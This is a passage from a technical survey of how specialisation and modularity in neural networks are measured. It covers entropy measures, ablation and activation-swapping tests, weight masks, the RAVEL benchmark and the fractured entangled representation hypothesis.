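$$I(A;B)=S(\rho_A)+S(\rho_B)-S(\rho)=0 .$$

It is zero for all 127 bipartitions, for every input and for both types of agent. If $h_j$ takes the values 0 and 1 instead of ±1, the conclusion is the same.

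The entropy of the first half is then a sum of separate contributions from its four units. Unit $j$ has two energy levels, $\pm E_j$, with $E_j=\sqrt{a_j^2+\Gamma^2}$, and the lower one has probability

$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta E_j}} .$$

The unit contributes $-p_j\ln p_j-(1-p_j)\ln(1-p_j)$ nats. Altman used $\beta=1$ and $\Gamma=0.5$, which gives the following values.

| Input to the unit, $\lvert a_j\rvert$ | Entropy of one unit | Entropy of four such units |
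|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 nats | 2.33 nats |
| 1 | 0.32 nats | 1.27 nats |
| 2 | 0.08 nats | 0.33 nats |

Four units can contribute at most 2.33 nats, when none of them receives any input. The entropies in the preprint are below this limit, averaging between 2.22 and 2.26 in the corridor and reaching about 1.9 for eight hidden units in the test of layer sizes. With four hidden units, each half has two, so the limit is 1.16, and the reported values are 0.80 and 0.84. These results don't prove that the code lacks a coupling term, since coupled units could produce similar numbers.

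Under the printed formula, a higher entropy means the units in the first half receive weaker inputs. Lowering $\lvert a_j\rvert$ from 1 to about 0.74 in all four units would raise the entropy by 0.38 nats, the size of the main result, while the two halves remained exactly independent. The measurement could still distinguish the two types of agent, because their runs differ in position, reward and other visible features, which determine the inputs. The classification would then reflect those features and would not be evidence that survival is more tightly integrated into the hidden units of Type A agents.

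The entropy of a part measures entanglement when the whole system is in a pure state ($S(\rho)=0$). The two halves then have equal entropies, and any uncertainty about one half must come from its entanglement with the other. But the hidden units here are in a thermal state at $\beta=1$, which has entropy of its own. A classical version of this error can occur in the duplicate layer, where the group $\{h_1,h_2\}$ has 1 bit of entropy because shapes vary, but shares no information with $\{h_3,h_4\}$.

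With fixed halves, the entropy is summed over the first four hidden units in an arbitrary numbering, so renumbering the units can change the score even when the model and the data stay the same. The mutual information would be zero under any numbering.

The preprint's difficulty with larger layers also fits poorly with its formula. If the units are uncoupled, the entropy of twelve or twenty units takes only twelve or twenty small calculations, so no approximation is necessary. Either the implementation contains a coupling that the preprint omits, or it builds a large matrix for a problem that doesn't require one. Anyone relying on the result should check the released code and later versions of the preprint for a coupling term. If there is one, the quantity to report is $S(\rho_A)+S(\rho_B)-S(\rho)$, computed for all 127 bipartitions and compared between the two types of agent.

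## Testing the groups by intervention

Recorded activations do not show how later layers use them. Suppose two networks contain the XOR layer and identify the shape and colour of each input. Both read the shape from $h_1$. The first reads the colour from $h_2$, while the second gets it by checking whether $h_1$ and $h_3$ differ. Both always answer correctly, and their hidden activations are identical on every input, so any score computed from recorded activations is the same for both.

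Flipping $h_1$ changes the first network's answer about the shape but not its answer about the colour. In the second network, it changes both answers. Flipping $h_3$ in the first network changes neither answer because no later layer uses $h_3$, even though it has 1 bit of information about the input. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow a comparison from two neuroscientists, in which a picture of a car's speedometer reveals the speed but little about what moves the car.

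### The basic test

An investigator tests a candidate group by altering its activations, leaving the other units in the layer unchanged and running the rest of the network. Ablation sets the group's activations to a fixed value, usually zero. Swapping, which many researchers call activation patching or an interchange intervention, replaces them with the group's activations on a different input. If a group carries only shape, ablating it should stop the network from identifying shapes but not colours. If the network processes a red square with the group's activations swapped in from a blue circle, it should answer "red circle". The same test works for subspaces, such as those found in transformers, if the investigator rotates the activations, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates back.

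The investigator measures how removing the group affects every factor, then repeats the test with random groups of the same size from the same layer, since removing any 20 units may do some damage. In an invented example, the network predicts two factors, each with two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Units set to zero | Shape accuracy | Colour accuracy | Share of shape lost | Share of colour lost |
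|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Group A, proposed for shape | 55% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Group B, proposed for colour | 95% | 65% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Random groups of equal size, average | 85% | 85% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two columns divide the fall in accuracy by 50 percentage points, the distance from a perfect score to guessing. Béna and Goodman's formula turns these effects into one score. For each group, subtract the colour effect from the shape effect, which gives $0.9-0.2=0.7$ for A and $0.1-0.7=-0.6$ for B. The separation score is half the distance between these numbers:

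$$F=\frac{\lvert 0.7-(-0.6)\rvert}{2}=0.65 .$$

The score is 1 if each group affects only its own factor and 0 if both groups have the same preference. Random splits usually score a little above 0 because the score uses an absolute value. If the highest of 19 random splits scored 0.21, the p-value would be 0.05. The investigator should report the whole table, because the score alone would not show that the network can still name many colours without group B.

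### Why an intervention can mislead

If a unit normally varies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero puts the layer in a state that no input produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recommends swapping because real inputs produce the swapped-in values. But there may still be no input that produces the swapped-in value together with the other units' values. In the XOR layer, every input turns on an even number of units, and flipping $h_1$ always makes the number odd. Training does not optimize a network to respond sensibly to such combinations.

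Backup pathways can make an important unit look useless, as copies do in the neuron knockout test. Suppose a later unit $g$ receives the shape from the duplicate layer and is 1 if either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is 1. Setting either to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero fixes $g$ at zero. Investigators should therefore ablate groups together as well as separately. Béna and Goodman cite research showing that single-lesion experiments can give biased or insufficient evidence about causes, including double dissociations, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and damage to another impairs a different one.

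Large groups tend to pass the half of the test that checks whether the intended factor changes. For example, swapping the whole layer changes the shape, but it also changes everything else. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of dimensions they swapped from about 1% to about 50%, larger features generally changed the intended property more often but also disturbed other properties more. Comparing groups of equal size prevents a group from scoring better just because it is larger.

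### Ablating clusters of units

Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) tested whether groups of units found by spectral clustering matter to a network's performance. They clustered the units of image classifiers by their weights or by the correlations between their activations, using 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They then divided each cluster by layer, ablated each resulting group, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

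More of the clustered groups did unusually large damage than expected by chance, but many did no more damage than random groups. Hod and colleagues report an average effect for each clustering, where 1 means that its groups did about as much damage as random ones. The averages were 1.06 to 1.21 for one ImageNet network (VGG-16), but 0.93 to 0.98 for another (ResNet18) and 0.68 to 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

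The researchers also checked whether ablating a group damaged some classes more than others. For every network and clustering they tested, ablating clustered groups spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than ablating random groups. But the units in a clustered group tended to respond to related features. Images optimised to excite a whole group usually excited clustered groups more than random ones, by the largest margin in the CIFAR-10 network with clusters based on activations. Both results make sense if a group detects something that many classes share, such as a texture, but the tests don't identify what any group detects.

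The clusters based on weights and those based on correlations did about equally well, which the researchers had not expected. Different measures of similarity, such as input-based and output-based ones, can produce different groups, so beating random groups does not show that a partition is the only good one. The ablation test also assumes that only one group performs each necessary sub-task, so a specialised group would seem unimportant if another group could take over its sub-task.

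### Separate modules without separate functions

Béna and Goodman built networks whose connections already formed two modules. Each module had 25 recurrent units and received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. Each module could have recognised its own digit and sent the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

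The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. Graph modularity for this design is

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new classifier to recognise each digit from one module's activations, they ablated one module at a time, and they checked whether a module's activations stayed more similar when one digit stayed the same.

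All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as $Q$ neared its maximum. A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to $p=0.11$, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is enough to pass on far more than one bit. A high $Q$ in a network's connections is therefore poor evidence that its modules do different things.

Specialisation was stronger in networks with fewer units or fewer connections between modules, and weaker when the two digits were often the same. It also changed while the network was running. In networks with many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, so an investigator would have found specialised modules at the first step but not at the last.

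For their ablation measure, Béna and Goodman froze the network, trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules, and then silenced one module. The result shows which module the new readout depends on, but the network's original output may depend on the modules differently. The other two measures gave consistent results, which makes the main finding more credible. However, all the evidence comes from small networks and simple tasks.

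*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a way to encourage specialisation directly, by making groups of units compete for inputs during training so that each input uses few groups and different inputs use different ones. The groups' activations come to correlate with the classes of the inputs, and the network keeps nearly its original accuracy. An ablation would still be needed to show that the network relies on a particular group for a particular class.

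### Learned masks over weights

A network can also use the same units but different weights for two tasks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore search for the weights that each task needs. They train a network on the full problem and freeze it. Then, using examples of one sub-task, they train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. The mask cannot rescale weights, so it cannot turn the network into a different one that way.

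To check whether the selected weights serve only one sub-task, the researchers invert the mask, removing the selected weights and keeping the rest. In one experiment, networks received four numbers and computed $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. The table gives percent accuracy for a feedforward network and an LSTM.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
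|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Those selected for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those selected for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

Removing the weights for the first sum nearly destroyed performance on that sum and barely affected the second. By the standard of the invented table above, this is excellent separation. But both sums require the same calculation, and the networks had learned it twice instead of using one adding module for both, as Csordás and colleagues had hoped. A high separation score can therefore reflect where information enters and leaves a network rather than a sensible division of its work.

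In another experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This suggests that the network used partly separate weights for the two operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but not to reuse weights.

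They found specialised weights in image classifiers too. They trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and others with one class left out, keeping the final layer intact. The weights kept only by the full mask mattered mostly to the missing class. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which often also have blue backgrounds. The masks thus helped show which features the classes shared.

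The method can miss duplicate pathways. If either of two pathways can perform a task, the penalty favors masks that drop one, so the selected weights are sufficient for the task but may not be all the weights the network uses for it. Inverting the mask would reveal the backup, because the network would still perform the task. Csordás and colleagues also note that the inverted test works only if the two tasks use entirely separate weights.

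### Swapping attributes in language models

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, applies swapping to facts in a language model. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The researchers give the model a sentence that ends "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the activations in that subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The same swap should not change the answer "French" when the sentence asks what language people speak in Paris.

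Two scores describe the results. Cause is the share of questions about the intended attribute for which the answer changes to that of the other city. Iso is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle}=\frac{\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}}{2}.$$

The researchers tested several methods on Llama2-7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the entity, such as a city, and reported results from each method's best layer. The first column is for entities the method had not seen, and the second is for new sentences.

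| Method | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Swap all activations | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Units, trained to raise Cause | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Subspace, trained to raise Cause | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Units, trained to raise both scores | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace, trained to raise both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

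Subspaces scored higher than sets of single units with the same kind of training, which is further evidence that units are often the wrong coordinates for a language model. The absolute scores are low, however, and several methods scored below 50%. A swap that has no effect would score 50% if the model answers every question correctly to begin with, because its Cause would be 0 and its Iso would be 1. Anyone using the benchmark should report Cause and Iso separately.

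Some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. The best method could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Complete separation would sometimes be a mistake. If a city moved from France to Japan, it would also move from Europe to Asia, so a model that changes the continent along with the country gives consistent answers, but its Iso score falls. Iso for the country attribute also rose with depth, from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and the best overall score came at layer 16 or later.

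Huang and Hahn (2025) and Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found separable parts when they intervened on newer models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their results show that some attributes have their own subspaces. They are weak evidence about how completely a much larger model divides its knowledge, because the tested models have at most about eight billion parameters and the researchers chose which attributes to test.

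### Information sent from one group to another

Swapping can also measure how much information one group sends to a later one. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable for this because two groups share information if they receive the same signal, even if neither affects the other. One proposal is to set group $B$ to values chosen at random from its usual distribution, regardless of the input, and measure how group $C$ responds. A natural way to write this is

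$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid do(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid do(b'))} .$$

$do(b)$ means that the investigator sets $B$ to $b$. Suppose a later unit $g$ copies $h_1$ from the duplicate layer. Then $g$ has 1 bit of mutual information with $h_1$ and 1 bit with $h_2$. When the investigator sets the units at random, $g$ receives 1 bit from $h_1$ and none from $h_2$, which matches the connections.

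If $g$ is instead 1 whenever $h_1$ or $h_2$ is 1, forcing $h_1$ to 1 always turns $g$ on, while forcing $h_1$ to 0 leaves $g$ equal to the shape. The information sent is then 0.31 bits for each unit alone, but 1 bit for the pair if the investigator sets both to the same value. Measuring the units one at a time therefore detects each of the backups, which setting one unit to zero does not, but it understates their joint importance.

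To score a whole network, the proposal would measure the information exchanged between groups under many partitions, find the partition with the least exchange, and divide the average exchange by this minimum. The authors were unsure which values to force on a group, how to handle groups that span several layers, and how to weight partitions that contain a very small group. The ratio is also undefined for a perfectly separated network, because the minimum is then zero. The authors had checked the basic measure only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

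### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

The two XOR networks at the start of this section have the same output but respond differently to a change inside them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce the less orderly kind, with fractured and entangled representations, even if its output is perfect. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as when Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

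Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each hidden unit's activation across all the pixels can be displayed as a picture too. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The copy's picture is practically identical to the original.

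In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Varying one weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. Varying single weights in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning.

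The trained network might still be orderly in other coordinates, like the rotated layer. Kumar and colleagues respond that the hidden patterns contain fine detail unrelated to the skull, and that the disorder remains when they display the principal components or move all the weights in random directions. The random-direction test is a good answer because it does not depend on the choice of units. The researchers selected the examples in the paper to show both networks at their best, but they published every sweep, so readers can check whether the examples are unusually striking. The disorder also persisted in networks that used only ReLUs.

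The comparison is less informative about why the networks differ. Visitors to Picbreeder had found symmetric shapes and a face long before the skull, so the evolved network inherited those regularities. The other network was trained only on the finished picture, which didn't require it to represent symmetry in a reusable way. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the representation. They also don't attribute the difference to gradient descent alone, citing earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target picture produced larger, more bloated networks than Picbreeder had.

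The evidence for language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues interpret these failures as signs that the models use different mechanisms for the same operation. That is possible, but a single mechanism could also fail on one kind of input, for example because a tendency to produce grammatical sentences interfered with replacing the words. Each comparison also used only three attempts per prompt.

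Correct answers would not show whether the hypothesis is true either, because the trained network draws a perfect skull. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires evidence from inside the models. Kumar and colleagues cite studies that found collections of narrow rules where one general procedure would be enough, including a 2025 study in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. But several rules working together are not necessarily fractured if the model uses the same ones whenever it adds.

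*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the hypothesis more formally, as a gap between representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. This makes clear what a test must detect, but it does not supply a measurement. For the skull, one could measure how symmetric each weight's effect is. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the change in brightness at a pixel, with $x=0$ on the vertical midline, and let

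$$\Delta_s(x,y)=\frac{\Delta(x,y)+\Delta(-x,y)}{2},\qquad \text{symmetry}=\frac{\sum\Delta_s^2}{\sum\Delta^2}.$$

The score is 1 if both sides change in the same way and averages 0.5 if they change at random. A wink changes only one side, so it also scores exactly 0.5. By this measure, the weight that produces a wink would count as disordered, even though it is one of the most meaningful in the evolved network.
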